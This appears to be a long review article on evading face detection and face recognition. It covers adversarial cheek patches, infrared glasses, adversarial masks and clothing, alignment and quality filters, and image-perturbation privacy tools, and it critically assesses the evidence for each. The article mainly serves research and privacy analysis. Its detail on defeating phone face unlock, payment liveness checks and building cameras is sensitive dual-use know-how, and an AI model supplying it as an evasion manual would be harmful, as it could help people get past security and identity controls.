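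Each wearer gets a personal design. Ma and colleagues photographed the wearer eight times with black-and-white checkerboard squares on the cheeks, at 30, 60 and 90 cm, from the front and from 30 degrees to either side, in bright and dim light. The software ran for about 15 minutes, and an office laser printer produced two patches of 5 by 6 cm.

Two such patches would cover at most a fifth of a box around the face that is 15 cm wide and 20 cm high. Ibsen and colleagues found that tattoos and paint over less than a third of the face hardly affected detection, so the pattern matters much more than the area it covers.

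### What Ma and colleagues measured

Ma and colleagues tested many devices and programs in a study with seventeen participants. They reported the results in different ways, and only some are rates.

| Target | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Light-DSFD and Yoloface, two research detectors | Share of 200 pictures missed at each distance |
| One detector running on video | Number of frames with and without a detected face |
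| Six newer research detectors | Confidence scores with and without patches |
| Camera apps on four phones and a laptop, two commercial apps, a surveillance camera | Example pictures |

The 97.5% comes from the first row, where the detector missed the face in 195 of 200 pictures taken at 60 cm. Ma and colleagues took the pictures at various times of day and from different angles, but they don't say how many came from each participant. Pictures of only a few people would be weaker evidence than the same number of pictures of many people, because a patch that hides a face in one picture will probably hide the same face in others.

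Patches computed with the earlier method of Kaziakhmedov and colleagues, or with a 2021 method by Zhou and colleagues, hid fewer faces from the same two detectors. Much of the difference came from using several public detectors to compute the patches. At 60 cm, adding PyramidBox to MTCNN improved the success rate by 40%, and adding FaceBoxes improved it by a further 12%. If these are percentage points, patches computed on MTCNN alone worked in only about 45% of the pictures.

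The participants also wore ten kinds of random patches, and Ma and colleagues report that the detectors consistently found their faces. This control rules out that any two squares of paper on the cheeks would hide a face. But they illustrate the result with pictures and give no detection rate, so a small effect of the random patches could have gone unnoticed.

### Phones, a payment app and a surveillance camera

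The tests on commercial products are the most striking but the least well measured. The camera apps on a Samsung, an iPhone, a Xiaomi and a Vivo phone drew a box around a bare face and around a face with random patches, but not around a face with computed patches. The Windows 10 camera app gave the same result. B612, a photo app that smooths skin and reshapes faces, left the face with computed patches unchanged.

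Alipay, a payment app, prompted a bare-faced tester to blink, to check that a live person was present. It prompted a tester wearing random patches to adjust the angle of his face, so it had found the face but needed a better view. When a tester wore the computed patches, the app reported that there was no face.

The surveillance camera was a model that many buildings installed during the COVID-19 pandemic to take visitors' temperatures. When the camera did not detect a face, its infrared thermometer took no reading. Lobby staff would presumably have stopped a visitor with no temperature reading and two printed squares on the cheeks. Ma and colleagues accept that people may notice the patches and say they focused on unattended cameras.

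These examples show that patches computed on public detectors can work on products whose software is secret, but a few chosen pictures are not enough to tell how often they work. Ma and colleagues describe the results as consistent across testers and conditions, but give no counts for any product.

A camera app's failure to detect a face is also weak evidence that other systems will fail. On the iPhone, the patches hid the face from the camera app but did not defeat Face ID, which measures the shape of the face with infrared dots. The other three phones used an ordinary camera for face unlock, and the patches defeated all three.

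### Lower confidence in six newer detectors

Light-DSFD and Yoloface date from about 2018 and 2019. To see whether the patches affect more recent designs, Ma and colleagues tested them on six other detectors: RetinaFace, SCRFD, CenterFace, YOLO8Face, DBFace and UltraFace. At each of three distances, they took 50 pictures in good light and 50 in near darkness (10 lux or less, about the level under street lamps).

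The patches lowered the confidence scores of most detectors in most conditions. Of the detectors tested, RetinaFace gave bare faces the highest scores, and it was also among those most affected by the patches. YOLO8Face and DBFace partly resisted the patches in good light but not in the dark. UltraFace could not find even bare faces in the dark, so its result there cannot be used to judge the patches.

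Ma and colleagues present these drops as evidence that the patches evade the newer detectors. But a detector misses a face only if the confidence score falls below its threshold, so a drop in average confidence does not determine the miss rate. For example, fifty pictures that all score 0.45 have the same average as fifty split evenly between 0.05 and 0.85, yet with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses every face in the first set and half of them in the second.

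They add that commercial systems often discard poor-quality faces, which would help the wearer. That is reasonable, but they did not test such a filter with the six detectors, so we don't know how many more faces it would reject. There is evidence that patches weaken detection at close range by RetinaFace and SCRFD, which are common choices in current systems, but nobody has worked out how many people these detectors would miss as a result.

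### Video and distance

Ma and colleagues also filmed a face with patches from three distances while the wearer moved and changed expression. They set the detector's threshold to a value they considered typical of a commercial system.

| Video | Frames | Frames with a detected face | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 | 5.4% |
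| No patches, all three distances | 647 | 647 | 100% |

The patch works very well when judged frame by frame, but the detector found the face at least three times in every video, so a system that needs only one detection would have found the wearer each time. If the camera recorded 25 frames a second, the video at 90 cm lasted about 14 seconds and averaged more than one detection per second, though the detections may have come in bursts.

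Ma and colleagues found that the patches worked better when the head was turned than when it faced the camera. Frontal faces are usually the easiest to recognise, so the frames in which the patches fail may also be the ones in which a matcher works well. But the patches still cover both cheeks in those frames, and the videos do not show whether a matcher would have identified the wearer.

The share of frames with a detection rose about tenfold between 30 and 90 cm, but three short videos are too few to establish a trend. Results from the still pictures were less consistent. In good light, the scores of patched faces rose steadily with distance for CenterFace, YOLO8Face and SCRFD. For the other three detectors, they fell between 30 and 60 cm and rose again at 90 cm. Ma and colleagues suggest that the camera captures the pattern less sharply from further away, and that some detectors blur it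 more by shrinking the picture.

A patch's pattern quickly loses detail as the wearer moves away from the camera, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and the detector shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across. At 60 cm, a patch 5 cm wide covers about 46 pixels. At 5 metres it covers between 5 and 6, too few to hold more than a crude pattern. The face itself would then be only about 17 pixels wide, and a detector might well miss it even without a patch. A street camera with a zoom lens would record the patch and the face in more detail. Ma and colleagues warn that long distances, poor lighting and blur could make the patches ineffective.

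### Smaller and less conspicuous patches

Anyone who meets the wearer in person will notice two squares of black-and-white pattern on the cheeks. Ma and colleagues tested smaller patches, 3 and 4 cm wide, against RetinaFace, YOLO8Face and CenterFace. The effect weakened rapidly on all three, and they concluded that 5 cm was the smallest width that still worked well. Patches high on the cheeks, near the eyes, lowered the scores more than patches near the mouth. The eye area also mattered in the tests on makeup and blurred photographs.

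Against RetinaFace, coloured patches worked less well than black-and-white ones in both bright and dark conditions. Lighting and camera hardware change colours, so the pattern that reaches the detector differs from the one the software computed.

A patch is less conspicuous on a medical mask, since many masks already have patterns. Ma and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the patch similar to a chosen decorative picture, then attached the patch to a mask. They report that the attack's success rate fell only slightly against Yoloface, the only detector on which they measured this change. The mask itself hides the mouth and the lower part of the nose, which may have contributed to the result.

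*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, describes SASMask, a mask pattern optimised to make the wearer match somebody else. The match requires the system to detect the face, so SASMask's success rates aren't evidence about hiding from detectors.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

No independent team appears to have published a replication of Ma and colleagues' results by October 2026, although their code and demonstration videos are public. Recent work on physical patches has concentrated on other targets. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, describes patches meant to hide whole people by lowering the detector's confidence, shifting its boxes and disrupting the step that merges them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues observe that recent physical attacks on face recognition often need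 special equipment or a separate computation for each person. The cheek patches also need a separate computation for each person.

A useful replication would have people walk towards a fixed camera from ten metres away, wearing computed patches, random patches or no patch, and count how many a current detector found at least once. Until someone does this, the 97.5% figure applies only to two research detectors and a person sitting at about laptop distance from the camera.

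## Do glasses, hats, infrared lights and patterned clothes hide a face?

Most of these items do not hide a face from an ordinary camera in daylight. Infrared lights and infrared-blocking lenses can spoil a picture only if the camera records infrared, and most cameras filter it out by day. Computer-generated patterns on glasses, hats and fabric masks mislead the matcher after the detector has found the face. In the best-measured test, a corridor system identified only one of 30 people wearing a mask with such a pattern. Patterned clothes mostly target software that looks for whole people, and nobody appears to have published a physical test in which they hid the wearer's face. There is better evidence for an ordinary scarf over the nose. In 2016, Facebook's detector missed 43% of the faces in one set of pictures of people covered this way.

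### Flooding the camera with light

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red and is invisible to people. Infrared would distort the colours of an ordinary photograph, so most cameras have a filter that blocks most of it. Many security cameras move the filter aside after dark and light the scene with their own infrared lamps. An accessory that relies on infrared may therefore have a strong effect on such a camera at night but none during the day.

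The Privacy Visor, which researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics presented in 2013, is a pair of glasses with several high-powered infrared LEDs. Wilber and colleagues explain that the LEDs wash out the face in the camera's picture, while people nearby see only odd-looking glasses. In 2015 the security company AVG showed a similar prototype with LEDs around the eyes and nose, according to Biometric Update's *AVG develops glasses that obscure face to facial recognition software*.

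How well infrared LEDs hide a face depends on how much brightness they add to the picture. Suppose a camera records brightness on a scale that stops at 255. In a dim room, a patch of skin measures 120 and the LEDs add 200, so the pixels reach the limit and the detail disappears. A filter that lets through 5% of the infrared cuts the added brightness to 10, and the face stays easy to see. Sunlight also weakens the effect, because the camera shortens its exposure. If it cuts the exposure to a hundredth, the LEDs add only 2, even without a filter.

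*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) describes quick trials that fit this explanation. In 2021 the researchers mounted infrared LEDs on glasses, but the glasses failed in daylight with one of their cameras. Ultraviolet LEDs worked in several kinds of light, but the eight LEDs made the frame bulky and needed awkward wiring. The researchers tried these devices on themselves and don't report whether the software missed the face or only failed to match it.

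AVG's prototype also had retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. A camera's flash sits next to its lens, so the material reflects the flash into the lens and overexposes the picture. The same should happen with a night camera that has infrared lamps around its lens. The effect depends on a light beside the lens, so the material should not hide a face in daylight without a flash.

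### Blocking infrared with a lens

Other glasses reflect infrared instead of emitting it. Zenni, an online glasses shop, sells lenses with a pink coating called ID Guard that does this. Zenni claims in its advertising that cameras use infrared to map people's faces. Doud (2025), in an article for the technology site Techlicious, wrote that most face recognition uses infrared, and that Zenni had designed the coating to make glasses more comfortable outdoors.

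Apple's Face ID uses infrared. In the test described in 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, nobody could unlock an iPhone by face while wearing the lenses, and the wearer's eyes appeared black in infrared photographs. But 404 Media judged, without measuring a match rate, that someone who took an ordinary photograph of the wearer in daylight would still have a good chance of finding a match in a database. As in the face-paint test, a locked phone doesn't show which stage failed.

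CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which someone wore infrared-blocking sunglasses in front of five video-based face recognition systems used for surveillance. All five matched the wearer correctly. The glasses cost about $70 to $100 and did no better than a $25 pair of ordinary sunglasses. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, credits the test to IPVM, a research outlet that covers security equipment.

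CaraComp's description of the test leaves out the lighting, the distance and the number of wearers. Its opening lists the iPhone's Face ID among the systems that spotted the wearer, but later paragraphs say the lenses can block Face ID. The result for the five video systems is still expected, because a lens that removes infrared does not change a picture made from visible light.

The lenses may have more effect at night. Reflectacles, which makes such glasses, claims that its lenses appear black on infrared cameras in low light and prevent measurement of the area around the eyes. The nose, mouth and outline of the face remain visible, as they do with ordinary sunglasses. A detector can often find a face in sunglasses, so black lenses are more likely to disrupt matching than detection.

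Cohen and Sharif (2023) designed a wearable accessory whose computed pattern misleads face matchers that use near-infrared pictures. The pattern doesn't block the camera's light, so a face in a clear infrared picture can still be matched incorrectly.

### Scarves, sunglasses and hats on Facebook

In 2016, Wilber and colleagues tested ordinary clothing and edited photographs. They uploaded pictures from two research collections to Facebook and recorded how often its detector found the face. The first three rows of the table come from one collection and the last four from the other.

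| What the person wore | Pictures | Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing over the face | 417 | 99.5% |
| Sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
| Scarf, usually over the mouth only | 417 | 88.0% |
| Nothing over the face | 883 | 99.8% |
| Hat | 183 | 94.5% |
| Hair over part of the face | 33 | 90.9% |
| Scarf, usually over the nose too | 151 | 57.0% |

Detection rates for the two kinds of scarf differ by 31 percentage points. Wilber and colleagues suggest that covering the nose caused this difference, but people in the second collection also closed their eyes more often when wearing a scarf. The result for hair is based on three missed faces out of 33.

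Faces with the nose hidden were also harder to detect in a third collection, of 1,345 faces photographed in everyday settings, mostly with something in front of them. Facebook detected 97.8% of these faces overall, but only 61.9% of those with the tip of the nose hidden. Covering the mouth lowered detection more than covering the eyes. Hiding the nose may not be the whole cause of the drop, because an object that hides the tip often hides much of the face around it.

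Drawing a bar across the eyes in edited photographs hid far more faces than sunglasses did. A thick white bar left only 2% of faces detectable, and a black bar left 21%. Wilber and colleagues think the white bar worked better because it replaced the dark shadows that detectors use. Sunglasses may have done so little because they leave that region dark, and because people wear them in many of the photographs that detectors learn from.

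There is much less evidence about special glasses. Facebook found the face in the published example of someone wearing the Privacy Visor. Wilber and colleagues say it missed some others, but they don't report how often. They also point out that strange glasses make the wearer easier for people to remember.

All of these figures describe a detector that is now ten years old, and they concern single photographs rather than video.

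### Glasses and hats that mislead the matcher

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter, 2016) studied glasses with patterns on their wide frames. Software adjusted the colours of the frames to change the identity that the matcher assigned to the wearer. Schneier (2016), in *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, described the glasses as printed with elements of other people's faces. The frames took up about 6.5% of the picture, according to Digital Trends.

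The researchers printed the frames on glossy photo paper for 22 cents a pair and wore them in front of a camera. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* reports that the glasses made the system identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich with a success rate of 87.87%. Digital Trends gave a success rate of 100% for avoiding identification, and described the wearer as flying "under the radar". The system must have detected the man's face to identify him as an actress, although that phrase suggests an undetected face.

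AdvHat (2019), by Komkov and Petiushko, moved the pattern to a paper sticker on the front of a hat and targeted an ArcFace matcher. According to Biometric Update's *Reflectacles develops eyewear to bypass facial recognition systems*, they tested it in different light, from different viewpoints and with the head turned. They measured success by how far the sticker lowered the cosine similarity between the wearer and the stored face. As with face paint, the sticker protects the wearer only if the similarity falls below the matching threshold.

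The glasses and the hat both look odd, and each needs a pattern computed separately for every wearer.

### One fabric mask for everybody

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, tried to remove both drawbacks by printing one pattern for all wearers on a fabric face mask, which few people would have noticed during the pandemic. They started with 500 photographs of 100 people. Their software built a three-dimensional model of each face and fitted the mask to it, with small random changes in position, colour and brightness. It then adjusted the pattern to minimise

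average of (cosine similarity + 1) / 2, plus 0.1 × roughness

The similarity is between the masked face and the same person's stored embedding. Adding 1 and halving the result puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.55. The roughness term favours smooth patterns, as it did for the cheek patches. The finished pattern looked like the lower half of a man's face, even when the software had learned only from photographs of women.

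In edited photographs, the mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. A pattern computed for a specific person lowered it by only about 0.1 more, so a universal design worked almost as well.

Zolfi and colleagues ran the physical test in a corridor with a security camera, using MTCNN to detect faces and ArcFace to match them. Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked down the corridor seven times, wearing a different mask or no mask each time. They set the matching threshold at 0.38, which allowed one false match in 100.

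| What the walker wore | Share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the walker |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

A person counted as identified only if the system recognised them in seven frames out of ten. The system identified one of the 30 people when they wore the computed fabric mask, and at least 25 in every other condition except the computed paper mask.

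As in the corridor test of designed makeup, the percentages exclude frames in which MTCNN found no face. They therefore can't show whether the mask hid anyone from the detector, although Zolfi and colleagues sometimes write that wearers evaded "detection". The seven-frame rule helped the wearers here too, because the matcher still recognised them in about one frame in 18.

Zolfi and colleagues' own remedy confirms that the detector had found the faces. They took the faces it had cropped from the corridor video, digitally replaced the computed mask with a plain blue one and ran the matcher again. Recognition rose from 5.72% of frames to 57.3%.

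Zolfi and colleagues computed the mask on the same matcher that the corridor system used. The effect was similar when they ran the recorded faces through other matchers. This is useful evidence that the mask also works on matchers it wasn't computed on, but all nine matchers in the study used the same general type of network, a ResNet, so we can infer little about how a commercial product would respond.

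### Disguises that designers invented

Six product designers came up with 120 ideas for avoiding recognition without computing any patterns, and Petrelli and colleagues tried 50 of them on themselves. The 19 that worked all covered the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false facial parts that left this area visible failed.

One of the failures was a mask printed with a false nose and mouth. Petrelli and colleagues think this contradicts the result of Zolfi and colleagues, but the corridor figures are consistent with the failure. Masks printed with an ordinary lower face reduced the number of recognised frames, but the system still identified at least 25 of the 30 people wearing them. Zolfi and colleagues' mask was more effective because of its computed pattern.

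For the main test, 39 people walked towards a camera at face height, as at an access gate. They wore dusty safety goggles, glasses or hats with lights, or snoods. The snoods were tubes of sheer fabric printed with lines, crosses or blobs and pulled over the whole face. The software examined two frames per second and assigned each video to the stored person it matched most often. The table gives the share of videos assigned correctly for the 22 white participants, the largest group.

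| Disguise | Best of 54 set-ups, 2023 | One newer system, 2024 | Same newer system, 3,000 strangers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Glasses, lights on | 59% | 55% | 57% |
| Hat with white lights on | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |

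The newer system, which combined MTCNN with a matcher called QMagFace, recognised people wearing snoods far more often than the older software did. The videos were the same, so the improvement came from the software. Someone who wore a snood to avoid recognition in 2023 could therefore have been recognised from the same recording a year later. Adding 3,000 strangers to the stored faces cancelled much of this gain, because a partly covered face could now be mistaken for many more people, but it hardly affected the recognition of bare faces.

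The results also help to separate detection from matching. With the newer system and only the 39 participants stored, the researchers counted 394 detected faces in the videos of white participants with no disguise, 361 with the lined snood and 428 with the lit hat. For the eight black participants, they counted 196 detected faces with the lined snood, more than the 159 with no disguise, but the system identified nobody correctly in the eight snood videos. The detector found these participants' faces despite the snood, but the matcher misidentified them.

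These counts are good evidence that the detector found many covered faces, but they can't be turned into miss rates because the videos varied in length. They may also leave out some detected faces. Adding strangers to the database reduced the count for bare faces from 394 to 373 with the same detector and videos, which should not happen if the count depends on detection alone.

Petrelli and colleagues also conclude that the hats with lights made black participants easier to recognise. But in their 2023 figures for the white lights, the best accuracy was lower with the lights on (75%) than with them off (88%). Among eight people, that is a difference of one person, which is too small to show that the lights made recognition easier or harder.

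The study is the best independent comparison of worn disguises. Its main limitation is that it tested only open-source programs, which the researchers ran on their own computer to protect the participants' privacy. They expected commercial systems to perform better.

### False faces on cloth

Clothing can also make a detector find faces that are not there. HyperFace, a textile pattern that Adam Harvey presented in 2016, consists of shapes that a Viola-Jones detector identifies as faces. The pattern is meant to make the software pick out these shapes rather than the wearer's real face.

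However, a detector reports every face that scores above its threshold. When it merges overlapping boxes, a false face on a shawl can displace only a box that covers much of the same area, so the box around the wearer's face remains. The pattern could help against a system that keeps only one face per picture, such as the largest or the highest-scoring. A system that accepts several faces would search for all of them, so if the cloth produced 20 false faces in a frame, the software would run 21 searches, including one for the wearer's face.

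Nobody appears to have published a count of how often HyperFace prevents a system from finding or matching its wearer. HyperFace also targets an old detector, and a neural detector may not detect faces in the same shapes.

Several fashion brands now sell clothes with large prints meant to confuse cameras. Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, describes one, Urban Privacy of Leipzig, and notes experts' warning that the effect varies with the system and conditions. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothes are mostly "security theater". He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing, or to assume that a design that passes a test will still work after the next software update.

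### Why hiding a body does not hide a face

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen presented his noRecognition project at the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON. Its software generates patterns by trial and error, learning from each one that a vision model detects, and has run about 31 million tests. The newsletter article *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* reports that the project scores its patterns against 11 models, including one extracted from a surveillance camera in use.

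The reported non-detection rates are 90% for a common person detector, 86% for face detection and 61.7% for the model from the camera. Nearly all of these results come from simulations of the print and the camera, and the project has left tests with real fabric, lenses and light for later. No single pattern defeats all 11 models. The project compares each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size to show how much the design adds beyond the effect of covering something up.

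Swearingen also wrapped a Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it into view of a roadside camera. He said the pattern worked, apart from the wheels. This was a physical test, but it tested whether a camera detects a car, not a face.

A result for a person detector is no better as evidence about faces. A person detector works on the whole figure, and a print on the chest can cover a large part of it. If a person fills a box 50 cm wide and 170 cm high, a print of 40 by 50 cm covers about 24% of the box but none of the face. Most faces remained detectable even against the computed backgrounds that Okano and colleagues tested, which surrounded the whole person.

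The person detector and the face detector also often run separately. In the corridor system that Zolfi and colleagues built, MTCNN searched each frame for faces without first looking for people, so a coat that defeated a person detector would not have affected it. Other systems may look for people first and search for faces only inside the boxes they find, so hiding the body could also hide the face. A buyer can't tell from the outside which arrangement a camera uses.

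The 86% figure for face detection is therefore the relevant one, and it needs a physical test with the wearer's face uncovered and the pattern where the garment would put it. If 86% is a rate per picture, the detector still has a 14% chance of finding the face in each frame, and about a 98% chance of finding it at least once in 25 independent frames.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera makers can't train their software on them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also makes it harder for others to check whether they work.

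## Can a face be detected and still be lost before matching?

Yes, a quality filter can discard a face the detector found, and a misplaced landmark can distort the crop so that the face matches less well. Alignment can also work against people who want to hide, because it changes the picture the matcher receives. In a 2026 test, a standard way of altering photographs prevented a match 54.8% of the time when the matcher received the whole photograph, but only 24.4% of the time when software first detected and aligned the face.

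### An eye landmark in the wrong place

Suppose a system aligns faces by the eyes alone, and a woman's eyes are level and 40 pixels apart in the camera picture. If the detector puts her left-eye landmark 4 pixels too high, on the eyebrow, the line between the two landmarks slopes by

arctan(4 / 40) = 5.7 degrees

The software rotates the picture to level this line, which tilts her upright face by 5.7 degrees. If the landmark is instead 4 pixels too far to the side, her eyes appear to be 44 pixels apart. The software shrinks the picture to bring them to the standard distance, which makes her face 9% too small.

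Most systems use all five landmarks. They calculate the rotation, scale and shift that bring the five points as close as possible to their standard positions, so four correct landmarks reduce the effect of an error in the fifth. Suppose the corners of the woman's mouth are 32 pixels apart and 45 pixels below her eyes, with the tip of her nose in the middle. The same 4-pixel upward error then tilts the crop by about 1.3 degrees and shrinks the face by about 3%.

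The matcher was trained on well-aligned crops, so a tilted or shrunken face usually lowers the similarity score. If the stored photograph has the same landmark error, both crops are distorted in the same way, and much of the effect should cancel out.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* gives an idea of how much such errors matter on large, clear faces. The researchers altered photographs to prevent matching, and the alterations also moved the landmarks by 2.56 pixels. This shift raised the share of photographs that the matchers failed to match by 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The landmarks from MTCNN and RetinaFace differed by 3.24 pixels, but swapping one detector for the other changed the success rate of the researchers' strongest attack by only 1.5 points.

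Those photographs were 256 pixels across, and the face filled much of the frame. On a face 15 pixels wide, the eyes might be 7 pixels apart, and an error of 3 pixels would distort the crop severely.

### Faces that a quality filter discards

*A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* shows how a filter can reject a correctly detected face. About 600 volunteers walked past a closed-circuit camera, and people labelled the frames as high or low quality. A high-quality frame showed the face turned towards the camera and fairly close to it.

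The filter uses the landmarks to judge which way the head is turned. RetinaFace finds the face, and the software expresses each landmark's position as a fraction of the face box:

horizontal position = (landmark − left edge) / (right edge − left edge)

If the box runs from pixel 200 to pixel 300 and the tip of the nose is at 250, its position is 0.5, as expected in a frontal view. If the nose is at 280, its position is 0.8 and the head is probably turned. A classifier trained on the human labels converts these positions into a quality score between 0 and 1. The size of the box indicates the resolution.

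The filter agreed with the human labels on 96.67% of the test images. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 images, 49 of them labelled high quality. If so, the filter discarded 42 images, including two of the high-quality ones, while an older filter, FaceQnet v2, discarded 17 of the 49 high-quality images. The new filter had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of labels, but the comparison shows that the choice of filter can decide whether a face reaches the matcher.

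The study's main result is that the false rejection rate fell from 13.19% to 0.04% with the filter on. The average similarity between a volunteer's camera images and their stored photograph rose from 0.66 to 0.76. But both improved figures cover only images that passed the filter, and the study does not give the share that failed.

A filter cannot make the matcher recognise an image it would otherwise have rejected. So if both rates come from the same set of images, the number of recognised images cannot have risen, and the filter must have discarded at least 13% of the set.

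A filter can still be useful, since a poor image may match the wrong person, but the study did not measure false matches. When someone on a street is looking down at a phone, the detector may find their face in every frame, and the filter may discard all of those images before the system searches the watchlist.

Dubai Police funded the study and own the footage. The filter checks only the face's direction and resolution, and the researchers note that it may work less well where scarves or other objects cover faces.

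### Privacy tests that skipped alignment

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* is about programs that slightly alter a photograph before its owner posts it online, so that face recognition can't match it. The paper uses "deployed pipeline" to mean the usual sequence of detection, alignment and cropping. Many published tests skip these steps and shrink the whole photograph to the matcher's input size.

The researchers examined 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026, mostly by reading their code. Only one, TIP-IM from 2021, aligned faces when measuring its success. Seven used the whole photograph, four cropped it to the detector's box without alignment, and one had no documentation of this step. Three of the 13 had no published evaluation code, so for those the researchers relied on the attack code or the paper.

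They then ran the same altered photographs through both kinds of preparation. The table gives the share of 1,000 photographs that no longer matched their unaltered originals, averaged over four matchers. They computed each attack on three of the matchers and tested it on the fourth.

| Attack | Whole photograph | Detected and aligned | Detected and aligned, attack designed for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
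| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

MI-FGSM is a standard attack from 2018 that can change every pixel by up to 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The budget-allocating attack, which the same researchers developed earlier, makes larger changes where they matter most, mainly on the face. An altered photograph in which the detector found no face counted as a success for the attack.

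The researchers retested only three of the 13 privacy methods, and alignment did not clearly weaken any of them, so these results do not show that most published methods fail after alignment. AMT-GAN and DiffAM, which digitally add makeup to make a face match someone else's, showed no loss once the thresholds were set correctly. TIP-IM, which was designed for aligned faces, did much better with alignment (42.9%) than without it (17.8%). Alignment clearly weakened only three general-purpose attacks and the researchers' own.

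### Why alignment weakens an attack

Cropping away the background weakened the attacks only slightly. Most of the loss came from resampling, the calculation that turns the original pixels into a smaller picture. Shrinking a whole photograph from 256 pixels to 112 takes a sample about every 2.3 pixels. The aligned crop is only about 199 pixels wide before shrinking, so it takes a sample about every 1.8 pixels and the face comes out 1.28 times as large.

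MI-FGSM's changes are mostly fine detail, and they work only if the software samples the photograph at the positions used to compute them. Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the small picture, without changing its scale, reduced MI-FGSM's success rate by between 11 and 55.5 percentage points, depending on the matcher. The budget-allocating attack's success rate fell by at most 3.5 points, because its changes are smoother, but it fell further when the scale changed.

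The remedy is to include alignment when computing the attack. At each step, the software moves the landmarks slightly at random, aligns and crops the altered photograph, and calculates how to change the original pixels to lower the similarity. Half the time it uses the whole photograph instead, so that the attack works either way. Designers of printed patches similarly average over angles and lighting. For the budget-allocating attack, random changes of scale alone gave about half of the improvement from 86.0% to 98.2%, and alignment gave the rest. LowKey, an earlier privacy tool, used this approach in 2021.

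The recovery was less complete on three newer matchers that were not used to compute the attacks. MI-FGSM fell from 40.9% with whole photographs to 1.9% with aligned faces, and its redesigned version reached 47.3%. The budget-allocating attack fell from 75.5% to 35.1%, and its redesigned version reached 83.9%.

The commercial service Face++ failed to match 13.1% of one set of MI-FGSM photographs, close to the 13.0% in the laboratory test with aligned faces. The laboratory test with whole photographs had given 72.0% for the same set.

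All of this concerns edited image files. The corridor tests of designed makeup and fabric masks do not have this flaw, because a camera filmed the wearers and a detector found their faces before the matcher received them.

### What the matching threshold changes

Ten of the 13 methods use the same four matching thresholds, one for each matcher, which the researchers traced to code from 2021. The thresholds are supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. The actual rate is between 0.8% and 2.0% with aligned faces, and between 2.3% and 5.4% with whole photographs. Photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, so their embeddings are more alike when the matcher receives the whole picture.

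For the matcher MobileFace, the inherited threshold is 0.302. The correct value for a 1% false match rate is 0.288 with aligned faces and 0.402 with whole photographs. An altered whole photograph that scores 0.35 against the original would count as a match, and so a failed attack, under the inherited threshold, but as a successful dodge under the correct threshold of 0.402.

The same error makes impersonation look easier, because a face needs a lower score to pass as someone else's. When the researchers corrected the thresholds for whole photographs, AMT-GAN's impersonation rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. These figures come from their own runs, and even their uncorrected rate for DiffAM was far below the 75.8% its developers published.

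The percentages in the table above use thresholds set separately for each kind of preparation. With the inherited thresholds, the measured loss from alignment would have been about half as large. The researchers therefore also compared the similarity scores directly, without a threshold, and both attacks in the table were again weaker after alignment.

### Attacking the detector and the matcher together

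Someone trying to fool face recognition may still want the detector to find their face. *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2023) gives two reasons. Some security systems raise a "no face alarm" when they detect no face in a picture, so hiding from the detector attracts attention. An impersonator also needs their face to reach the matcher.

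Singh and colleagues computed patterns for eyeglass frames that act on both stages. The software minimised

total loss = α × detection loss + matching loss

where α sets the relative importance of the two goals. For a face that should stay detectable, the detection loss rises when P-Net, MTCNN's first network, gives the face a lower score. For a face that should disappear, it rises when P-Net gives a higher score. The matching loss moves the embedding away from the wearer's stored face or, for impersonation, towards another person's.

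They tested three combinations on five people, with five photographs of each person per combination. The table gives the range of the five people's average P-Net scores.

| Aim | Frames | No frames | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be detected and match somebody else | Large | 0.78–0.93 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Be detected and match nobody | Large | 0.71–0.89 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.79–0.94 |
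| Avoid both detection and matching | Thin | 0.74–0.87 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.39–0.55 |

Large frames with a random pattern hid so much of the face that the detector missed it. Frames of the same size with the computed pattern raised the detection score above that of the bare face. So covering part of a face need not make it harder to detect if the pattern on the covering resembles the features the detector responds to.

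According to the published figures, the first attack fooled the whole system every time for four of the five people and two-thirds of the time for the fifth. The other two succeeded every time for all five people, although the accompanying text describes the third as working for "almost all identities".

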